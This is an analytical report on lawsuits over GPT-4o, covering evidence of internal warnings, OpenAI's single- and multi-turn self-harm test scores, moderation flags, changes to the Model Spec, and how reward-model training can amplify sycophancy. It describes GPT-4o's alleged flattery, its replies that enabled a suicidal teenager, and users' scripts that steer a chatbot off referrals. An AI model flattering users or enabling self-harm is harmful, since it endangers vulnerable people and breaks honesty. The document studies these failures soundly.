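*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported how Altman described himself in court. When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and that Musk said he would appeal. The case was about OpenAI's nonprofit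 mission, so the verdict neither supports nor undermines the claims about GPT-4o.

The trial also made private papers public, including Brockman's diary, but no emails, memos or minutes about the decision to launch GPT-4o on 13 May appear to have emerged from the trial, the families' suits or the state attorneys general. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), Florida bases its account of Altman's character on an April 2026 New Yorker article for which the reporters interviewed more than a hundred people. It quotes a board member who called Altman "unconstrained by truth". Apart from the defendants' public statements, Florida makes all its allegations upon information and belief.

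### Where the "internal warnings" came from

Tech Justice Law Project used the phrase "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" when it announced its seven suits; none of these named critics supplied it. One of those suits, *J. Irwin AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025), shows how the lawyers arrived at a similar claim.

Their account of the launch (paragraphs 129 to 138) closely follows the Raines'. Nobody in it warns that GPT-4o flatters or manipulates people.

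The lawyers use stronger language in their legal claims. In paragraph 202 they allege that OpenAI knew or should have known of severe risks to people with mental health problems, partly through "safety team warnings". In paragraph 227 they say such warnings helped give the company "actual knowledge of specific dangers". Both paragraphs refer back to facts "described above", but the only relevant facts about the GPT-4o launch are the request for more time and the general criticisms of OpenAI's safety work, neither of which identifies the danger to people with mental health problems.

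Earlier in the complaint (paragraph 123), in their history of the company, the lawyers do use the words "safety team warnings" when discussing ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for businesses. They do not say what the warnings were about. They say Altman released the product in November 2023, but OpenAI had launched it that August.

The complaint's evidence of sycophancy comes mainly from 2025. The lawyers cite OpenAI's explanation of the failed April update and Altman's comments that August about users' attachment to its models. They also credit "OpenAI's own research" with a finding that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair conflicts and more convinced that they are right. That finding comes from a study published in October 2025 by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. None of this can show what OpenAI's leaders knew in May 2024.

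The Lines complaint has a heading about the release of a "Dangerously Sycophantic Version of GPT-4o". Beneath it, the lawyers cite OpenAI research from March 2025 that linked emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness. They also allege that OpenAI had never studied users' attachment to the chatbot before then. That allegation may support a claim of carelessness, but it makes an informed warning in 2024 less likely. Staff could have had misgivings without a study, but they would have had less evidence to put before Altman.

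In the Winters complaint, Tech Justice Law cites a more relevant document, the GPT-4o system card, in which OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to do more research on "anthropomorphism" (people treating the model as human) and "emotional overreliance". The card covers the model in question and a risk close to the one alleged, but it is weak evidence of an early warning because OpenAI published it in August 2024, after the launch. However, signs of attachment had appeared in early testing, so someone at OpenAI may have discussed them before the launch. An email or test report showing that Altman had heard about them by 13 May would be much better evidence than any resignation letter.

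Put in order of date, the criticisms show how little of the named testimony concerns GPT-4o:

| Date | Who | Subject | About GPT-4o? | About sycophancy or mental health? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By November 2023 | Sutskever | Altman's honesty and treatment of executives | No | No | The Star; Tech Justice Law, Lines complaint |
| Before 13 May 2024 | Unnamed safety staff | Time for testing | Yes | Not reported | Kahn and colleagues |
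| 17 May 2024 | Leike | OpenAI's priorities, safety culture and computing power | Not named | No | Kahn |
| Late May 2024 | Toner | Altman's candour with the board up to 2023 | No | No | *First Amended Complaint* |
| After the launch, exact date not given | Saunders | Rushed safety work | Not named | No | Tech Justice Law Project, Irwin complaint |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Treating the model as human and relying on it emotionally | Yes | Yes, emotional reliance | Tech Justice Law, Winters complaint |
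| May 2026 | Murati | Altman's honesty with executives | Not named | No | Khaleej Times |
| May 2026 | Toner and Campbell | Missing or late safety reviews of earlier models | No | No | Tech Justice Law, Lines complaint; Shopifreaks |

### Why the record may be incomplete

Former staff had a financial reason to keep quiet in May 2024. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. The agreements also barred them from acknowledging that the clause existed, and anyone who refused to sign would lose their shares too. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's shares and was changing its exit paperwork.

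The lack of a public warning about sycophancy does not prove that nobody gave one privately. But fear of losing shares has become a less convincing explanation for the lack of public warnings. Several former employees have since criticised OpenAI openly, some of them under oath, and none of those whom the plaintiffs quote has described a warning about sycophancy in connection with the May 2024 launch.

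A more specific allegation that OpenAI overruled safety staff surfaced in September 2026, but it concerns a different event. Thirty people who were present at a mass shooting in Canada that February sued OpenAI and Altman. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they allege that the safety team recommended reporting the alleged shooter's ChatGPT account to the authorities, and that executives including Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, overrode the recommendation. The plaintiffs in the GPT-4o cases name Altman as the person who rejected the request for more time, but they have yet to name anyone who warned him that the model was sycophantic.

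## What the safety tests measured and what they missed

The plaintiffs rely on OpenAI's own test scores as well as the criticisms by former staff. The Raines say the scores show that the company used the wrong kind of test for a model built for long conversations.

### One reply or a whole conversation

In a single-turn test, each prompt starts a new conversation. A grader, usually another AI model, checks the single reply against the company's rules, and the score is the share of replies that break no rule. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, which makes them useful for comparing models.

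In a multi-turn test, the model receives the earlier messages in the conversation along with the latest one. The earlier messages can change what the latest one means. For example, an ordinary request may be alarming if the user talked about wanting to die an hour before. The earlier messages can also include the model's own mistakes, which it may repeat.

The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) compares two kinds of multi-turn test that OpenAI has used. In the older kind, the tester supplies a finished transcript and the grader scores only the model's next reply. In the newer kind, a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, so the conversation can go in many directions, and the grader scores every reply.

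### From 100% to 73.5%

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and included scores for GPT-4o for comparison. According to the Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, GPT-4o scored 100% in single-turn tests on "self-harm/instructions" and 73.5% in multi-turn tests.

The Raines describe these figures as success rates for "identifying" such content, which is slightly misleading. OpenAI's measure is the share of replies that contain nothing its policy forbids, so a score of 73.5% means the grader found forbidden content in about one reply in four.

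The multi-turn score appears to come from a set of tests that OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks. In the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had built this set around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. The score does not mean that GPT-4o gave dangerous instructions to one in four people who asked for them. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, so some of the test cases may have been ones it had failed.

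The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the tests as close to a "worst case". They typically used very long conversations that already contained bad replies from earlier models, and the model under test had to recover. OpenAI gave this description in November 2025, so it may not fit every conversation in the August set.

Nobody can convert the 73.5% into a failure rate for ordinary use without knowing what share of self-harm conversations are as hard as those in the test. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4o failed only in conversations that hard, and at the same rate as in the test. It would then fail in about 0.27% of all self-harm conversations if one in a hundred was that hard, and in about 2.7% if one in ten was.

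The selection is also a reason not to attribute the whole drop to the length of the conversations. The multi-turn test was harder as well as longer, and OpenAI had introduced it because its models were already scoring close to the maximum on the older one. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to ask the same question twice, once alone and once at the end of a long conversation.

GPT-5 did better in the same category, but not by much at first. The version OpenAI released on 15 August 2025 scored 80.5%, and an updated version scored 89.0% in October. GPT-5 therefore had a milder form of the same weakness more than a year after the disputed week of testing. This suggests that one hurried launch doesn't fully explain the problem, and that OpenAI still hadn't worked out how to make its models reliable in these conversations.

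### What the scores say about May 2024

The Raines infer from the GPT-5 system card that OpenAI tested GPT-4o "almost entirely" with single prompts. That is plausible for the automated scores, but the Raines overlook the outside red teamers, many of whom held multi-turn conversations with the model in 2024. Red teaming mostly produces examples of bad behaviour, though, and a company cannot easily tell from examples how often the behaviour occurs or whether a new version is worse.

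It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o scored 73.5%. OpenAI says in its 2026 system cards that its scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models. If it did the same in August 2025, the figure is for GPT-4o after more than a year of updates, and the launch version could have scored higher or lower.

The history of OpenAI's other tests is stronger evidence. In October 2025 it added a benchmark for emotional reliance and a mental health benchmark for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI noted that neither was available when it launched the August version of GPT-5. When OpenAI later tested that version, the model scored 50.7% on emotional reliance and 27.3% on mental health.

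These cases were also chosen to be hard, so the scores exaggerate how often GPT-5 went wrong in everyday use. Even so, OpenAI had released GPT-5 without knowing either result. It created these benchmarks about 17 months after releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, so it cannot have run them on that model before release. OpenAI has told the court that GPT-4o passed mental-health testing before its release, but that testing must have used another method.

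This supports the Raines' complaint that OpenAI ran the wrong kind of test more strongly than their complaint that it spent too little time testing. OpenAI's leaders are also less likely to have had clear evidence of the danger, because the company had not yet built the tests that would have produced it.

### How safeguards weaken

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

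OpenAI said it had "learned over time" about this problem, without giving a date. According to the Raines, OpenAI either discovered the flaw in its shortened tests and released GPT-4o anyway, or found out in the months that followed. The post doesn't show which is true. Only the first would mean that the company knew of the flaw at launch, but the second could still support a claim that OpenAI should have warned users or withdrawn the model.

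The Raines also accuse OpenAI of hiding the flaw until their lawsuit forced it to speak. That overstates the case, because the low score they rely on had been public for 19 days by then. OpenAI had also admitted in a post a few weeks earlier that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". But publishing a score in a technical report does little to warn a teenager who has been talking to ChatGPT for months.

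OpenAI had some reason to worry about long conversations before GPT-4o. In 2023 Microsoft temporarily capped the length of chats with its Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, after finding that long sessions were more likely to drift from the intended tone. This made long conversations an obvious thing to test, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew how GPT-4o would behave with a suicidal user.

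Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each reply has a probability of 0.999 of being safe. The probability that 300 replies in a row are all safe is 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times:

0.999^300 ≈ 0.74

If a model scored 99.9% on a safety test of single replies, about a quarter of its 300-reply conversations would still contain at least one unsafe reply, assuming each reply carried the same independent risk. If it scored 99%, only about 5% of those conversations would be safe throughout (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). For a heavy user, 300 replies is not many. The Raines allege that Adam was having more than 300 chats a day with ChatGPT by April 2025, and that the two eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

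The calculation assumes that every reply carries the same risk and that one failure does not affect the next. But a reply about geometry carries almost no risk of this kind, so only replies on dangerous subjects should count. Failures probably also cluster, because a bad reply stays in the conversation and can encourage another. For the same average error rate, clustering would mean that more conversations had no failures and the rest had more of them.

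The odds of a conversation staying safe fall further if replies become less safe as it goes on. If the probability of a safe reply fell from 0.999 in the first hundred replies to 0.995 in the second hundred and 0.99 in the third, only about 20% of 300-reply conversations would be safe throughout. A single-turn test would miss this decline because it measures only the first reply.

### The 377 flagged messages

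As a safeguard beyond the chat model itself, OpenAI runs moderation software that estimates how likely a message or image is to involve self-harm, violence or sexual content. The Raines say this system analysed everything Adam sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Its confidence was above 50% for 181 of them and above 90% for 23. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025.

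It is not clear whether these scores come from OpenAI's records or from lawyers who later ran the chats through OpenAI's public moderation tool. If the lawyers produced them, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not necessarily what its systems registered at the time.

The Raines say that the software gave a self-harm risk score of 0% to the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, although months of earlier conversation pointed to danger. OpenAI acknowledged in its August post that the software that blocks ChatGPT's replies sometimes let through content it should have stopped, usually because it underestimated how serious the content was.

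A single flag from OpenAI's self-harm detection tool is weak evidence that someone is in danger. The Raines quote OpenAI as saying that the tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the tool were 99.8% accurate on both those messages and the rest, it would catch 499 of the 500 but also flag about 2,000 harmless ones, so four out of five flags would be false alarms.

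A tool this accurate is very unlikely to have wrongly flagged the same person 377 times, especially when the weekly number of flags kept rising. The Raines argue that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for such patterns, and that doing so would have revealed a user who needed immediate help. Based on their figures, this is one of the strongest parts of their case.

However, detecting a risk and acting on it require separate systems. In an August 2025 post, OpenAI said it sent conversations to human reviewers when it detected users planning to harm others. The reviewers could ban accounts, and OpenAI might alert the police to an imminent threat. It said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The post mentions no comparable human review for users who might harm themselves.

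The Raines say that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of Adam's conversations, even though ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book. The comparison is imperfect, because refusing to reproduce a book does the user little harm, whereas ending a conversation could leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. But OpenAI could have switched to a more cautious model, shown its warnings more insistently or asked a trained person to review the conversation.

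OpenAI later adopted some measures of this kind. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company said in September 2025 that it was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said applied safety rules more consistently. That month it also introduced parental controls, which can notify parents of safety concerns about a teenager's use.

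In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described a system that comes closer to what the Raines say was missing. The system writes short notes about serious warning signs and keeps them for a limited time so that ChatGPT can consider them in a later chat. OpenAI said that changes made as part of this work improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the rates before and after.

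The flags date from months after the launch on 13 May 2024. They are relevant to how OpenAI ran ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025, but they are not evidence of what the company knew at launch.

### What OpenAI tested later

OpenAI published its most useful comparisons with GPT-4o in October 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages and compared an updated GPT-5 with older models. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance, and 39% fewer in those about psychosis, mania and similar problems.

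These percentages are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. If GPT-4o had given bad answers in 40% of the self-harm cases, GPT-5 would still have done so in about 19%. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so it was sometimes unclear whether an answer was good or bad. But GPT-5 improved on all three subjects, which is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o's replies could have been considerably safer.

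OpenAI also reported that, in automated tests, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult self-harm conversations, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5 (not GPT-4o). OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. At the same rate, about 1.35 million people a week would be having such conversations.

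In the same post, OpenAI announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In the first results, released on 3 March, GPT-5.3 Instant's replies complied with OpenAI's self-harm policy 91.1% of the time, compared with 92.0% for its predecessor. OpenAI published a fuller set of results that August in *GPT-5.6* (2026).

| Self-harm test | What the grader scored | Result | Source |
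|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, published August 2025 | One reply to one prompt | GPT-4o: 100% | *First Amended Complaint* |
| Hard multi-turn cases, published August 2025 | Final reply | GPT-4o: 73.5% | *First Amended Complaint* |
| Apparently the same cases, October 2025 | Final reply | GPT-5: 80.5%, then 89.0% after an update | OpenAI |
| Simulated conversations, August 2026 | Every reply | GPT-5.5 Instant (June version): 96.7%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 90.1% | OpenAI |

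The scores in different rows are not directly comparable because the tests differ. Even tests with the same name can change. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on simulated self-harm conversations in March 2026 but 81.6% in the August results. For this reason, OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards.

The August results also show that newer models are not always safer. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, saying it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. That may be a fair judgment, since the simulated users are deliberately difficult. But the 90.1% score is per reply. If each test conversation contained ten replies and failures were independent, only about 35% of conversations would be free of violations.

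OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI also reported significant gains on tests using conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent.

OpenAI's published results for the simulated conversations don't include GPT-4o, so they don't show how the model would have performed at launch. A direct test might still be possible, because OpenAI kept dated versions of GPT-4o available to developers after removing it from ChatGPT. Researchers could put the same questions to the May 2024 version in a new chat and again after hundreds of messages. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

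## How the rules on suicide and self-harm changed

The Raines object to the instructions OpenAI wrote for its models as well as to how it tested them. In the *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that the company weakened its rules on suicide and self-harm on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, and again on 12 February 2025, eight weeks before Adam died. A one-page summary of the amended case, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), calls this "intentional misconduct". The claim is easier to check than most others because OpenAI published all three sets of rules.

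### The three texts

The earliest text is a set of guidelines for the human reviewers whose feedback OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported that the guidelines were dated July 2022 and that OpenAI updated them that December and published them in February 2023. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* said the company was sharing only "a portion" of its guidelines, on political and controversial topics.

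OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), published on 8 May, separates rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the revision of 12 February, replaces this scheme with levels of authority. Users cannot override a "platform" rule but can override a "user" default by explicitly asking for something else.

| Text | Requests for self-harm content | A user who talks of suicide |
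|---|---|---|
| 2022 guidelines | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | No separate instruction in the part the Raines quote |
| 8 May 2024 | "Must not encourage or enable self-harm" (a rule) | Help the user feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" (a default) |
| 12 February 2025 | "Must not encourage or enable self-harm" (platform level) | Similar but longer guidance, now with "never change or quit the conversation" (user level); always advise immediate help if the user is in imminent danger (platform level) |

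### Whether OpenAI removed a flat refusal

The Raines read the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide. They say OpenAI dropped the ban because refusals interrupted users, made them feel less connected to the chatbot and reduced the time they spent using it.

The 2022 wording is probably narrower than the Raines' reading of it. It applies when a user "requests" inappropriate content, and someone who writes that they feel hopeless has not requested anything that promotes or depicts self-harm. But their reading has some basis. OpenAI defined the self-harm category more broadly than the violence category, which covered only content that promoted or glorified violence or celebrated suffering. It also made an exception for sex education under adult content but none for suicide prevention. A cautious reviewer could have concluded that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss suicide or self-harm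 at all.

OpenAI's training may have differed from the published guidelines. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had trained its models "since early 2023" to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. If so, the supportive approach was more than a year old when GPT-4o came out. But OpenAI said this on the day the Raines sued, so the reviewers' instructions from 2023 would be better evidence.

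The May 2024 text still called for some refusals. In one of its examples, a user asks for ways to die, and OpenAI marks a refusal with an offer of help as correct and a list of methods as wrong. The Raines say in one paragraph of their complaint that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests", and in a later one that OpenAI had eliminated the refusal rule. Both statements can be true only if the old rule covered all talk of suicide and the new one covered only requests for help carrying it out.

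In the text, the ban on enabling self-harm was a rule and the instruction to stay in the conversation was a default, so the ban took priority wherever they conflicted. The Raines also call continued engagement the "primary directive" and the ban secondary, which reverses that order.

The examples also suggest that OpenAI's "change or quit" instruction was a warning against brushing people off. When a user says they might kill themselves, the approved reply expresses sympathy, suggests talking to someone they trust and gives two crisis lines. OpenAI marks three other replies as wrong. One changes the subject, another tells the user to be positive, and a third says the chatbot is not a therapist and refers the user to a hotline.

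The rules still had a serious gap, because OpenAI gave no instruction for a user who returns to the subject every day for months and set no point at which the model should stop. The model had to judge, message by message, when support was turning into help with a plan. A flat refusal requires much less judgment, which matters because OpenAI's safeguards became less reliable in long chats.

### The February 2025 revision

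The Raines say OpenAI weakened the rules again by leaving self-harm out of a list headed "Do not generate disallowed content" and putting it under "Take extra care in risky situations". Their summary says this reduced the ban to an instruction to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" and allowed ChatGPT to help with suicide as long as death was not immediate.

This is a misreading, because the words about imminent harm belong to a separate rule, which OpenAI illustrates with a gas leak and unsafe scaffolding. The self-harm rule has its own heading and still says that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", whether or not the danger is immediate. The section on risky situations also contains the ban on helping a user who says they want to build a bomb, so OpenAI did not reserve it for mild cautions.

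The revision did change the tone. In the 2024 text, OpenAI had simply told the model to encourage users to seek support. Now it told the model to acknowledge their feelings, praise them for reaching out and "gently encourage" them to consider more support "when appropriate". The sample refusal for a user asking about methods also now ended with an offer to keep listening. The Raines can fairly argue that OpenAI was now asking for more warmth and conversation.

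They summarise the new guidance as three steps: acknowledge emotion, reassure and continue engagement. They argue that ChatGPT's replies to Adam followed those steps exactly. But the summary leaves out OpenAI's instructions not to normalise harmful behaviour or enable self-harm. If the complaint quotes the replies accurately, several broke those instructions. That makes the replies better evidence that OpenAI failed to enforce its rules than that the rules called for such replies.

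The timing is also less telling than it looks. According to the Raines' summary, self-harm language appeared in 1.6% of Adam's chats in January 2025, 11% in March and 17% in April, while his use grew from a few dozen chats a day to 300. The revision fell within that period, but a worsening crisis could have produced the same pattern without any change in the rules. (The percentages also seem to come from a different measure than OpenAI's moderation flags. Seventeen per cent of 300 chats is 51 a day, whereas the complaint puts the flags at just over 20 a week.)

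Neither version of the Model Spec mentions keeping people on ChatGPT for longer. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gives customisability, transparency and intellectual freedom as the aims of the February update. A company is unlikely to state a commercial motive in a public rulebook, so establishing whether one drove the changes would require internal drafts and messages, and the Raines have not quoted any.

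### Assuming good intentions

The Raines blame the rushed launch for contradictory rules, which required ChatGPT to refuse suicide requests but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they intended.

The May 2024 text contains no such ban on asking. By default, the model was to assume good intentions and to ask clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear. The ban first appears in the February 2025 text, nine months after the launch, so the rush to release GPT-4o cannot explain it.

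OpenAI placed the ban on asking users about their intent in the section on illicit behaviour. This rule told the model never to ask "for the purpose of determining whether to refuse or comply", but it applied only where nothing else ruled out complying. The instruction to assume good intentions also applied only outside the limits set elsewhere, including the self-harm rule.

The Raines' argument does reflect a real difficulty, however. A user can ask a dangerous question without giving a reason, or say it is for a story, and a model trained to assume the best of users and not question them might well answer. The Raines go further and say OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to ignore the accumulated evidence about Adam and assume innocence each time. The February text is evidence against that claim, because it included an instruction to consider context and, where available, the user's history.

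### The comparison with copyright

The Raines also say that OpenAI's rules required a flat refusal for copyrighted material but "relegated" suicide to a section about taking care.

OpenAI's written rules on suicide and copyright had equal status. Both were among the rules of May 2024, and both were at platform level in February 2025. If anything, the copyright rule was softer, since OpenAI told the model to respect creators' rights "while striving to be helpful to users". When the model refuses to copy out a book, the chat can continue because the user can ask for something else. Similarly, the model could withhold suicide methods and keep talking, as OpenAI's text required.

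The comparison works better as a criticism of what OpenAI achieved in practice. Software can recognise a copied passage by comparing it with the original, but encouragement to die is harder to detect because it can take many forms and build up slowly. That explains why the rule against copying might hold better than the rule against encouraging suicide, but it is also a reason for OpenAI to have put more effort into the second.

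### Refuse, redirect or keep talking

Clinicians and technology companies have no agreed standard for how a chatbot should answer someone who is suicidal. The Raines want OpenAI to restore what they call a "bright-line rule" against engaging with users about self-harm. In support, they cite an open letter that a group of clinicians published on 17 September 2025. The clinicians recommend that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying "I am not a human and cannot provide the support you need" and then directing the person to someone they trust and, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line.

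The clinicians' message directs the user to human help, which is much more than "I can't answer that". But it conflicts with OpenAI's approach, because it closely resembles the reply that OpenAI marked as wrong in both versions of the Model Spec, which begins, "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one." This is better evidence for the Raines than their claim about a lost refusal rule, since it shows OpenAI teaching its models to avoid something close to what these clinicians later recommended.

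Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who runs the suicide-prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, describes a middle course in an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances, *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025). She says chatbots should act "less like 'therapists' and more like bridges". In her view, they should never discuss methods, should repeat every time that they are machines, and should judge how urgent the danger is. For someone in acute crisis, she suggests that the chatbot offer to get them through the next ten minutes, connect them to 988 and share calming steps while they are on the line.

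Whiteside's coalition also wrote to OpenAI, possibly in the letter the Raines cite. She says the coalition urged developers to avoid "carceral responses", which presumably include sending the police. The Raines, by contrast, say a reasonable system would have alerted the authorities and ended the discussion.

The case for a firm refusal or a quick handover is that it is simple, is easy to test, and gives a lonely user less reason to treat the chatbot as a confidant. BMJ's *LLMs and mental health* (2025) argues that involving clinicians in training the models is not enough to resolve concerns about vulnerable people using them, even though OpenAI reports fewer bad replies.

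One argument for continuing the conversation is that a refusal might be the first response a young person gets. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* says that young people often ask AI about things they hesitate to discuss with anyone else, including suicidal thoughts. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Crisis Now that chatbots usually answer a person in crisis with, in effect, "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else." Giving a phone number may not help much either. Platformer noted that users can easily ignore such messages, and OpenAI's safety systems lead, Johannes Heidecke, told the newsletter that a button connecting people directly might work better.

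Whiteside cites no trial comparing these approaches among suicidal users, and one would be difficult to run ethically. Her middle course seems the most sensible, because it combines a firm ban on providing suicide methods with a few minutes of support and a handover to a person. It also suggests that OpenAI's text fell short, because the company told its models to stay in the conversation and mention help, but not to use that time to connect the user with a person.

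### From a written rule to a trained model

Publishing the Model Spec could not have "reprogrammed" ChatGPT, though the Raines write as though it did. OpenAI intended the first draft as guidance for researchers and for the people who create training data. The people creating the data write or rate sample replies, and training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones they prefer. In the draft, OpenAI said it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form".

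GPT-4o launched five days later, so it is very unlikely that OpenAI trained the launch version on that text. OpenAI did say that parts of the draft came from documentation it had already used in training, without saying which parts. If they included the guidance on suicide, GPT-4o may well have learned it, but then OpenAI must have adopted that guidance before 8 May. Both possibilities weaken the claim that OpenAI changed the rule at the last minute for the launch.

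OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually describes behaviour it hopes to reach within three months. It gives four reasons why its models may fall short:

- Training may lag behind a new version of the text.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that breaks the rules.
- No training can cover every situation that arises in real use.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently somewhere new.

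The last two are especially relevant to Adam's case, since few training examples are likely to resemble months of daily conversation with one troubled teenager. The Model Spec also doesn't cover memory or monitoring, although both affect what happens to a user in danger. With that post, OpenAI released tests of how well models follow the Model Spec and reported that newer models did better. It acknowledged that part of the improvement came from judging older models against newer rules.

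The Model Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wanted but weaker evidence of how GPT-4o behaved. The instructions and sample replies OpenAI used in training would be much more useful for a design claim.

### Later versions

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions, which teaches a model to give a partial or general answer when a full one would be unsafe. This did not restore the flat refusal, and it moved OpenAI further from the bright-line rule the Raines want.

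Some later changes address their concerns. In February 2025, users could override the default guidance on supporting distressed users, but not the ban on enabling self-harm. Whiteside told Frances that suicidal people share scripts instructing a chatbot to play a therapist and never refer them to professionals. In the 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to not letting customisation in ChatGPT override any principle above the lowest level, "guideline". That ought to make such scripts less effective, if the models comply.

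By March 2026 the Model Spec also included extra safeguards for users under 18, and OpenAI cited a commitment not to optimise replies for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, also from 2026, states that when users are at risk of self-harm, the company aims to avoid helping with harmful acts, calm the situation and guide people to "real-world support". ChatGPT now offers local crisis resources, encourages users to contact professionals or people they trust, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases.

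## How GPT-4o became sycophantic and what OpenAI knew

Part of ChatGPT's training rewarded replies that people liked, and people often like agreement. Researchers had described this problem before GPT-4o came out. In April 2025, the problem forced OpenAI to withdraw an update within days of its release.

### How training can reward flattery

Companies usually teach a chatbot what people want in three steps:

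1. The chatbot writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
2. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each reply a score.
3. The chatbot writes many more replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

OpenAI adds other reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec. Training can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody intends it to. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference and further training can strengthen it.

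Suppose that users keep stating a false belief, and that the chatbot at first agrees 30% of the time and corrects them otherwise. When raters see one reply of each kind, they prefer the agreeable one 55% of the time. In the most widely used type of reward model, the difference between the two scores is then the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for what ideal training does with such scores:

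new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

β is how strongly training favors high scores. Each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22.

| β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 20 | 55 | 96% |

A 55 to 45 preference for agreement has produced a chatbot that agrees almost every time. If raters preferred corrections by the same margin, agreement would instead fall to about 5% at a β of 10. A chatbot that at first agreed with only 1% of false claims would agree with only about 7% at a β of 10, so the risk is greater where the model's initial answers are mixed.

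Real training is messier than this formula, but Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They added false beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept only the one with the top score. The more replies they chose from, the more sycophantic the results became on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and the less sycophantic on the rest.

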